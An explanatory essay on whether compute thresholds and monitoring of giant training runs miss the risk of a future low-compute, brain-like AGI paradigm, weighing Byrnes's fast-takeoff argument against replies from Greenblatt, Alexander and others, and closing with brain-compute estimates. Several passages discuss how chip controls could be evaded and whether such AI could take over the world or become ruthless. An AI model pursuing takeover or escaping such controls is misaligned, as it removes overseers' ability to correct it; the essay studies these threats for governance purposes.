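# Whether large AI training runs draw attention away from the risks of AI methods that need little computing power

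## Training compute, and why policy came to watch it

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when computers work through many examples and adjust the numbers inside the model until it does well on them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), training compute for notable models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs, and governments and safety researchers now watch those runs closely. Some researchers expect the most dangerous AI to come instead from a new kind of learning algorithm that needs little computing power, and they think safety work and regulation aimed at giant training runs are misdirected.

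### Amounts and speeds

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the size of a training run. Adding or multiplying two numbers is one FLOP. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. People easily confuse the two, but a rule that limits one need not limit the other.

A high-end graphics card for computer games manages about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 80 trillion operations a second. The H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for data centres, has a peak speed of 990 trillion. (Chips run faster on less precise numbers, and these two figures assume different precisions, so the ratio between them is rough.)

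A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time, and only a few developers can afford one. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, still listed the largest known run as that of Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One gaming card at full speed would need some 200,000 years to perform that many operations, while 100,000 H100 chips at 30 percent of their peak speed would need about half a year.

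Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that a training run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars for 10²⁵ FLOP, a size that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to reach. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million.

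Grok 4's training run is the largest known, but a larger one may well have taken place and outsiders could not tell. Many developers do not publish enough to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch does not use the method for "reasoning" models, which do a good deal of extra computing each time they answer.

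### One curve per algorithm

Most of the models at this scale are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human text. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

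A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, such as training LLMs on human text. Better ways to split text into pieces for the network, or to spread the work over many chips, are refinements within that paradigm. People disagree about what counts as a new paradigm. When developers began to train LLMs by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, some people considered this a new paradigm, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, treats it as one more addition to LLMs.

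Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds them. A low-compute paradigm would be a new approach to AI that reaches human-level ability or more with far less training compute than today's frontier runs use. Nobody has publicly shown one. Byrnes expects it to be what he calls brain-like AGI, which would learn by algorithms resembling those of the human brain.

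Inside the LLM paradigm, compute buys performance at a predictable rate. Researchers describe the rate with scaling laws, which are curves that they fit to many training runs of different sizes. The usual yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, and loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers find by experiment. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and another tenfold increase lowers it by another 11 percent. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before, but companies could be fairly sure in advance that it would lower the loss, and they kept paying. However, Sastry and colleagues note that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict success at any particular task, which can improve suddenly.

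A scaling law holds only for a given architecture and algorithm. In the 2020 study that made these laws famous, the curve for the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, differs from the curve for an older design, the LSTM. Both designs learned from text, so even a change much smaller than a new paradigm was enough to move the curve. For a new paradigm, nobody knows a or b. Byrnes concludes that today's curves are irrelevant to it, which seems right, but this also means they cannot show whether the next paradigm will need a lot of compute or only a little.

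Within the paradigm, too, capability depends on more than the size of the training run. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. Such improvements add up to algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. Researchers state this as a factor per year. Some improvements save the same share of compute at every size of run. Others, called scale-dependent innovations, save a larger share as the run grows, so a developer with little compute gains little from them.

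### Why regulators reached for the chips

Building AI takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. A government that wants to influence what developers build has to control at least one of these. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that compute is the easiest to control, and they give four reasons.

Compute is detectable because large clusters use a lot of power and occupy buildings that satellites can photograph. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip occupied by one job is unavailable for any other. Access to a published algorithm is harder to restrict because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government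 tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute can also be measured, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas nobody has a good unit for a researcher's talent. Its supply chain is concentrated too. In 2024 TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

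Sastry and colleagues grade each input as high, medium or low on these four properties, using their own judgement rather than measurement. They grade compute high on all four and no other input high on any. Algorithms, the input that matters most for a low-compute system, are graded low on both detectability and excludability, meaning a regulator can hardly see who is using an algorithm or stop them from using it.

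They also defend watching the training of models, not only their use. A single copy of a finished model runs on modest hardware. Once its owner posts it online or a thief takes it, no regulator will find every copy. During training, the whole project usually depends on a large, visible machine.

This plan can still work as training costs fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everybody reach a higher level for the same money. The richest developers benefit too, so they tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones. A regulator who watches them gets some warning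 before those abilities spread. But the model assumes that all developers have equal access to improvements in efficiency. If a small group found a much better algorithm and kept it to itself, that assumption would fail and the regulator would not get the warning.

This reasoning led to the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A compute cap goes further and limits how many operations or how much hardware a developer or researcher may use.

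Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controlling compute works best when a given ability requires a lot of it, and when that compute is expensive and has to be housed in a large data centre. Some specialised models need much less. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and successors trained on biological data might help someone identify new pathogens. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, partly to protect privacy. They acknowledge that focusing on deep learning, which uses far more compute than some other AI techniques, biases their analysis towards the conclusion that compute is important. If somebody could train a highly capable *general* system on a gaming card, their proposal would leave it unmonitored.

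### Two claims that come apart

Critics of watching large runs make two claims. The technical claim is that a dangerous low-compute paradigm is plausible. Byrnes, for example, guesses that something like a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. The attention claim is that watching large runs draws attention away from preparing for such a paradigm. People tend to make both claims together, but either can be true without the other.

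Even if the technical claim is true, the attention claim may be false, because the people who work on chip registries and reporting rules might never have worked on new learning algorithms. Alarm about giant data centres may also have drawn money and staff into AI safety that later went to other questions. There may also be little policy on low-compute methods to neglect. Byrnes considers it a waste of time to talk about regulating researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and he allows that it is marginally helpful for governments to know where the giant data centres are. If he is right on both points, a legislature that passes a compute threshold has given up very little. The threshold could still crowd out technical research on how to make a low-compute system safe, but that is a narrower loss than the slogan about looking in the wrong place suggests.

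Now suppose that the technical claim is false. Grants, conferences and laws might all crowd around large runs and starve the study of alternatives, so that the attention claim is true, and for AGI it would not matter. A customs service that searches only container ships is neglecting rowing boats, and rightly, if nothing dangerous fits in a rowing boat. (Specialised biological models would still be a worry, but they belong to the existing paradigm of deep learning and Sastry and colleagues already have them on their list.)

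The two claims also need different evidence. Studies of the brain, past trends and small experiments can help show whether a low-compute paradigm is plausible, but not what safety researchers would do if they spent less time on LLMs. Counting papers or laws comes closer, but it shows where attention is rather than what that attention displaced.

### What compute might be the bottleneck for

Much of the argument turns on whether compute is "the bottleneck" in AI, and people use the phrase in three senses.

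Compute is the bottleneck for training if a developer who already knows the method still needs a very large machine to build the system. This is clearly true of frontier LLMs, since the outline of the method is public but only a few companies can pay for the training run. The technical claim is that compute will not be the bottleneck for the system that matters most.

Compute is the bottleneck for discovery if researchers need large experiments to find new methods. The transformer is the usual counterexample. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up every training run in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. That is about 1/500,000 of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and a current gaming card running at full speed could do the same computation in under a week. But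 the total leaves out any failed experiments that preceded the published ones, and all the earlier research the paper built on.

Leading companies do spend a great deal of compute on experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer, explained that a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm before committing to a long and costly run. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer had about as much compute as earlier researchers, but also that compute is arguably a major driver of algorithmic progress, because it lets researchers try more designs and notice effects that appear only at scale.

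One of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue is ZeRO, a technique for training very large models across many chips. Its inventors needed a negligible number of operations (FLOP) to test it, but they needed hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about that of fifty H100s. A strict cap on hardware could therefore have stopped ZeRO, even though a cap on total operations would not have.

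Compute is the bottleneck for governance if dangerous projects cannot go ahead without hardware that an authority can see and withhold. That depends partly on how much compute it takes to discover a method and how much it takes to train a system with it. If discovery takes a lot of compute but training takes little, a regulator could monitor the large clusters used in the search, but could no longer control the system through chips once the method leaked. If discovery takes little compute but training takes a lot, as was arguably the case for LLMs, a compute threshold would miss the discovery of the method but cover the training of the system.

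If the search and the training both need little compute, as Byrnes expects, chip controls can't prevent either one, and at most they limit how many copies somebody can run at once. The controls can also fail when both need a lot of compute, if smugglers move enough chips or developers learn to split one training run across many small sites.

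## The argument for a dangerous low-compute paradigm, and the replies

A decade or two ago, people who worried about AI often described a small team whose program would go from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or months, on very little hardware. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was the best-known advocate of this picture. Most AI safety researchers now consider it extremely unlikely or already refuted. Byrnes wrote *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 to defend a version of it. His argument runs roughly like this:

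1. The human cortex runs a learning algorithm that is enough for general intelligence and that nobody has yet worked out.
2. LLMs lack this algorithm, and no amount of scaling or extra training will take them to ASI.
3. The scaling curves of LLMs are no guide to how much compute a different algorithm needs.
4. An AI with the missing algorithm could reach human level on about a thousandth of the training compute of a 2022 LLM.
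5. Once such an AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from ASI.
6. So tens of thousands of actors could train ASI from scratch, and it would help governments only a little to know what the giant data centres are running.

Byrnes argues for the undiscovered algorithm and the short research gap, and he supports the point about scaling curves by noting that the transformer's curve differs from the LSTM's. But the conclusion about governance also depends on his belief that LLMs will fall short of ASI, which he says outright he won't defend, and on the compute figure, for which he refers readers to an older essay.

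### The algorithm in the cortex

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less uniform and random, and then learns. For readers who doubt this, he points to the whole brain instead. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with that same design later invented farming, science and rockets, though life on the savannah had done little to prepare them for these.

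Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the cortex do, and the simulations behind some of them are toy models without practical use. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a system that can do what the cortex does. Since nobody has such a system, Byrnes concludes that an important learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

The brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible without a data centre, but it is weaker evidence that the missing algorithm differs in kind from the ones we have. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The reader also noted that several newer network designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it, and suggested that they might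 all face the same limit, with most gains coming from scale. Another reader answered that the limit might apply to the whole approach, as Byrnes would predict. A third, who had modelled the deeper parts of the brain, suspected that the cortex does much the same kind of thing as a transformer and that AGI will look like an LLM with extra parts attached.

One objection is that, given the money at stake, somebody would already have found a far better paradigm if one existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he offers a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that has carried a million-dollar prize for years and whose proof might turn out to be short and elegant. The suitcase is a poor comparison, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve luggage. The Riemann hypothesis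 is a better one, but it also suggests that the search could last a very long time. Byrnes guesses that it will take 5 to 25 years, though he doesn't claim to know.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, tries to put numbers on the wait. His targets are people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too distant to worry about. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted A years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that a successor arrives within the next s years is

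P = s / (A + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. That gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 50 percent within sixteen years and 25 percent within about five. He thinks the wait will be shorter than these estimates suggest, because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast and AI systems will start to contribute.

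The formula uses no information about the problem itself, and its answer depends on which event starts the clock. Alexander's own list of landmarks runs from the first neural networks in the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. The median wait for anything comparable would be about seventy years if the clock starts at the first landmark and two years if it starts at the last. His estimate is a fair answer to someone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away, since that person has no better formula, but it supports little else.

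A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that only the success of LLMs makes people expect AGI soon, so anyone who thinks LLMs will fail should relax. Someone replied that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use as much compute as a human brain may use in a lifetime, for roughly $200,000 each. But the same person thought this alone should not push anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent.

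### What LLMs lack

Byrnes's argument depends heavily on his claim that LLMs can't reach ASI, which he mostly asserts. If they can, the first dangerous system may well come out of an enormous training run, and the people who watch such runs are watching the right thing. In 2025 he illustrated the claim by pointing out that people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without a smarter being assigning them tasks. The AI systems of the time couldn't do this, and he expected that LLMs never would, whatever tools or training developers added.

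By early 2026 LLM agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had improved a great deal. Liron Shapira, a software engineer who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Byrnes about what this meant for his view. Shapira said he hardly looked at his own code any more. He also cited the research group METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, and whose latest figure was around fourteen hours of human work. Byrnes granted that this progress would have surprised him if he had been made to guess beforehand. He also stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau". He explained that they may keep improving, just as chess engines keep getting better at chess, but he now claims that in some respects they will never match a human brain.

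The main ability that Byrnes thinks LLMs lack is building new concepts on top of other new concepts indefinitely. An LLM keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and developers normally freeze these before release. Anything the model learns afterwards has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Byrnes thinks an LLM might invent a new mathematical concept if people had already done all the work leading up to it. But he doesn't think it could then spend months developing a whole field from that concept with all the new knowledge held in the context window.

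He asks us to imagine millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in much the same position produced language, science and the world economy, and he expects that the LLMs would not. He also argues that someone who packs groceries every day develops a feel for the work, while an LLM that did the job for a year would have no such feel in its weights.

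Researchers call this ability continual learning, and they disagree about how hard it is to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei sees some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the more modest forecast that note-taking alone may become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, even if the weights never change, because models are getting better at writing notes for themselves and using them sensibly later. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues) still treated the matter as an open question, and observed that most of the field approaches continual learning as a problem of managing the context.

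Byrnes has two answers. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, he argues that training a model to imitate people who learn does not make it a learner. If engineers surround an LLM with a program that collects data and repeatedly retrains it, any continual learning comes from that program. His argument there does not cover whether such a program could work. His second answer concerns training LLMs by trial and error. A commenter on his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* highlights two of its points. The first is that a model learns something from every word of human text, whereas trial and error needs vastly more text to teach it as much. The second is that trial and error may mainly teach a model when to use ways of reasoning it has already copied from people.

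Shapira suggested having another process take notes on what the AI does and starting a new training run every few days. Byrnes replied that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice tasks, much of it for coding, so nobody should generalise from how good LLMs have become at code. That is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that Shapira's fix would fail. Later in the interview, Byrnes added that if somebody did get open-ended learning to work in an LLM, the LLM would become more alien and more ruthless. The kind of AI he fears could therefore emerge in a very large LLM, in a data centre that regulators already watch, and need not come from a low-compute method.

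The capabilities of AI in 2026 haven't refuted Byrnes, partly because he has narrowed his claim. It now allows that LLMs can write almost any everyday software, solve Olympiad problems and perhaps contribute new mathematics, so a new theorem from an LLM would hardly count against it. Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, but Byrnes offers a practical alternative. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code would. A clearer test would be whether an agent that does one job for a year develops a deep understanding of it that its training data didn't contain.

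Byrnes thinks that LLMs could not wipe out humanity and then run the world without it, but he is less sure whether they could take over the world. When Shapira asked whether open-ended learning is really necessary for a takeover, Byrnes leaned towards yes but ended up saying he didn't know.

### A thousandth of the compute

Byrnes's compute figure is a guess based on his views about what the brain computes. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, mostly in 2022. Ten H100 chips at peak speed could perform a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²² FLOP, in a little over three weeks. This fits his expectation that developers will use about ten H100s and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

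The estimate fits less well with Byrnes's more famous claim, that training on a single gaming card might take many months. A card that manages 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would need eight years, so his claim requires a further saving of perhaps ten times, some of which could come from running the card at lower precision. The difference matters little for policy, because ten H100s are cheap to rent and, in Byrnes's view, practically impossible to track.

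Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He mostly accepts that such an efficient algorithm can exist, but he argues that inventors usually produce a bad version before a good one, so the first system in the new paradigm will probably waste compute. To match top experts, it might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and it might already be better than people at certain tasks. Whoever owns a big cluster can run it anyway. Greenblatt expects someone to use a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

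Suppose Byrnes is right that training brain-like AGI will eventually take 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Greenblatt is right that the first useful version will need a thousand times more. Training that first version would then take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4 and twice the European threshold. The two men can therefore agree on how much compute brain-like AGI will eventually need and still disagree about whether a compute threshold would catch the first version.

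Byrnes expects researchers to remove the wasted computation early, while the paradigm still looks irrelevant, because nobody would run a year-long training if they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster and then train in weeks. That is plausible for a university group, which has no alternative. But a company with 100,000 chips could try a rough version at scale, and would have good reason to if it already showed promise.

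Greenblatt puts the chance of something close to the old basement scenario at about 3 percent, though he says he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. He defines the scenario as a small team with less hardware than 32 H100s taking a system from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks, before any richer group has built powerful AI. He also assumes that the richer groups aren't deliberately holding back. Byrnes's prediction is a good deal less strict because it allows up to two years for the same progress, so the 3 percent is not Greenblatt's estimate for Byrnes's view as a whole.

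Greenblatt also sees investment in AI as some evidence for the gradual view. If that view is right, early AI systems should attract massive investment before AGI arrives, and they have. The basement view didn't imply this, and Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect before AGI. Greenblatt puts the strength of the evidence at about two to one, which should sway an undecided person but not a confident one.

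His case also doesn't depend on LLMs reaching ASI. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65 percent chance that LLMs, with further training, will have been the key to it or to the full automation of AI research. He sees only about a 30 percent chance that ASI will come from scaled-up LLMs, and says he is more confused about that number.

### Thirty person-years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of AI progress in 2014 with an informal equation:

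rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of AI progress, progress is rapid because automated researchers increase the effort faster than the problem gets harder. Reaching superintelligence in that scenario takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes expects similarly rapid progress with the ordinary number of researchers, because he thinks recalcitrance in the new paradigm will be very low. He thinks the AI could improve itself, but wouldn't need to in order to become superintelligent quickly.

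Byrnes's main reason is that LLMs learn by imitating people, while a brain-like AI would learn from scratch. LLMs reach a useful level early by copying human text, but it is then unclear how they would get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to reach that level without copying. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, had to work its way up to human skill, then surpassed it with a little more effort. Byrnes argues that any flaw that could stop a brain-like AI from becoming superhuman would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it did such work, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn.

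Greenblatt disputes the history, arguing that game-playing programs took many years to progress from the level of a decent human player to that of the best one. He also argues that a simple core idea doesn't guarantee fast progress. A thirty-page guide could explain the essentials of a modern LLM, he says, but today's models still took years of work.

He also estimates how much extra compute AlphaZero needed to improve, measuring skill in standard deviations (SD) among human players. A skilled player is perhaps 2 SD above the median, the best human about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 SD for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, expects a slower rate of about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase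 once AI systems match top humans in general. At that rate, gaining the 3 SD that separate the best human from a strongly superhuman system would take about 300 times more compute. If Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP were enough to match the best human, a strongly superhuman system would need 6 × 10²⁴, which is too much for a basement project. These estimates all rely on a scale taken from board games, where skill is much easier to measure than general intelligence.

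Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, and the algorithm can't be worthless until the last part is in place. The algorithm might consist of twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. Researchers could have an early AGI after finding some of them and still face years of work on the rest. A reply compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers improved steam engines gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the final piece is in place.

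Byrnes answered that he never denied a long period of poor performance. His 0 to 30 person-years start only when the new paradigm does something impressive that LLMs can't do, and everything before that counts as the "seemingly irrelevant" stage. This makes his claim easier to defend, but also less dramatic than it sounds. There may be years of working prototypes, but they would look like a minor academic specialty with a few niche uses, and nobody would treat them as a warning.

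The new paradigm could also merge with the old one. Greenblatt thinks developers could mix imitation into almost any method, for example by training a brain-like system on 10²⁶ FLOP worth of the best human data. The system would then become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability and on a larger machine, and the jump would be smaller. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. If her brain instead made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would probably learn less. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Those programs played decently, but a different method overtook them.

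Greenblatt replied that if Byrnes's comparison holds, LLMs will automate a substantial part of human work before the new paradigm overtakes them, and it will overtake them on vast computers, as it did in Go, rather than on hardware in a basement. Byrnes had called the comparison imperfect, and it seems to support Greenblatt's view more than his own.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what could slow a new paradigm down. Byrnes says a gradual rise requires an obstacle that lets AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming ASI through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that once people understand the brain in outline, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will supply the details. Greenblatt suggests that compute efficiency could be the obstacle. Engineers may have to improve it a thousandfold, step by step, as they have with LLMs.

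Byrnes returned to this in a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026. He thinks the popular story of a long series of algorithmic improvements in LLMs is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, it reflects LLMs' dependence on data and compute, a dependence brain-like AGI would not share. If he is right, the slow improvement of LLMs is poor evidence about the next paradigm. The note does not address chess and Go programs, which were not LLMs and still took years to progress through the range of human ability.

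### Who would run it first

Byrnes's tens of thousands of actors become relevant only once the method is known and developed. Some group has to have it first. He thinks a deliberate slowdown at this stage would require a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy, and would gain months at best. He also doubts that the public would see much of the new AI before it became superintelligent. LLM companies release products partly because they need revenue and investment to pay for more compute. Developers of a paradigm that needs little compute would not face that pressure, and would rather improve the next version than sell the current one.

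Alexander expects the existing AI companies to be the ones that use any new paradigm. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up, but the data centres now exist. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. Progress would then continue from wherever LLMs left off, at about the same rate.

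Alexander wasn't writing about regulation, but his forecast is relevant to it. If the new method first proves powerful at a handful of companies, a government that already inspects those companies has a chance to notice, provided it looks at more than the size of the run. Training Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP system in a giant data centre would still fall hundreds of times below the European threshold, so a rule that counts operations would not catch it. Inspectors might, if they know what code the machines are running.

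Another part of Alexander's account supports Byrnes's argument. Alexander says that while scaling still works, new paradigms aren't necessary and the leading companies won't risk pursuing them. The companies have various proposals they will try if scaling stops working. Until then, the people with the strongest reason to develop a new paradigm are outsiders with small budgets, who have little hope of beating the companies at LLMs. If a method works well at small scale, one of these outsiders could discover that before any company thinks the method is worth a large training run.

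### Whether LLMs will find the algorithm themselves

Byrnes's critics also reply that LLM agents might do the research that leads to the new paradigm. Every large training run would then bring the low-compute paradigm closer, so trying to slow or supervise large runs would address the cause of Byrnes's problem rather than distract from it.

Byrnes assumes that LLMs will help researchers, as the programming library PyTorch and Google's search engine do, but will never become independent researchers themselves. He also says he isn't sure he cares whether they do. He considers the world before the paradigm shift the lesser problem, many people are already working on it, and he wants to prepare for the world afterwards.

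Shapira's experience with coding agents makes the comparison with PyTorch look strained. He described an agent finishing jobs in half an hour that would once have taken him a weekend. But this is one programmer's account, and writing software to order is not the same as research.

In the same interview, Byrnes said that LLMs struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done or written about, unless AI companies have commissioned special data for it. A new paradigm would be far from both existing work and the commissioned data, so rapid progress in coding doesn't show that LLMs could invent one.

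Even if LLMs can't invent a low-compute paradigm on their own, they could help somebody else invent one. Agents that are good at coding but poor at new ideas may contribute little if the search requires one deep insight about learning, but a lot if it requires thousands of small experiments with strange designs. In that case, they can write the code and run the tests while a person decides what is worth keeping. Byrnes himself thinks that progress towards AGI currently depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find. These researchers have small budgets, so cheap coding agents could be worth more to them than to a large company.

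Greenblatt estimated the chance that a new paradigm or a large algorithmic advance would cause a sudden jump in capability equal to at least two years of ordinary progress. He put it at about 10 percent before AI systems can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any time before extreme superintelligence. So roughly half of the probability he gives is for a jump after large models have taken over the research.

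In that case, compute could limit discovery even if it doesn't limit training. Thousands of agents running experiments day and night need many chips, and when they run on a company's servers, the company can see what they are doing and cut them off. A government could slow the search by limiting the use of agents for this research or by delaying the next generation of models, but these controls would stop working once the method leaked.

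## Estimates from the human brain

Byrnes bases his figure for training compute on the brain. He estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. Multiplying that speed by the time a person takes to grow up gives a total for training. Both numbers are rough, and people who start from much the same neuroscience reach totals that differ by many powers of ten.

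### Counting spikes

The most thorough attempt to estimate the speed is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between brain cells. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses and makes them more or less likely to fire. A program that reproduced these effects could match the brain's abilities, even if it ignored most of the chemistry inside each cell. The speed it needs is

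FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. One is enough for simple models of a synapse, and the rest is a margin for complications. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning too, though he is less sure of that. His central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he considers more likely than not to be enough. He sees a less than 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

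Carlsmith also tried scaling up from a part of the nervous system that computers can partly imitate. Starting from the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on which model of the retina he uses. Another method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, so an ideal computer on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain takes more than this, but he doesn't consider it a strict limit, because the brain may not work by ordinary FLOP.

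These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, not of the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares making them to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that a certain number is enough but not whether fewer would do. The estimates also assume that the computer has all the memory it needs and can move data fast enough. In practice, Carlsmith notes, those resources often run out before FLOP/s do, so his figures don't show which real machine would match a brain.

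### Byrnes's lower figure

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's formula and chooses lower inputs. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵. The higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk, and from a calculation that rounded several numbers up and assumed every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers the lower firing rate. These inputs give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second. He assigns one FLOP to each, partly because one theory he finds plausible reduces much of the computation to logical ANDs and ORs.

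Byrnes would put the estimate lower still, because simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm the neurons carry out. A laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor does thousands of times as much work as one that multiplies them directly. Byrnes also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's exact software imitation of it struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, although less exact imitations that were good enough had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

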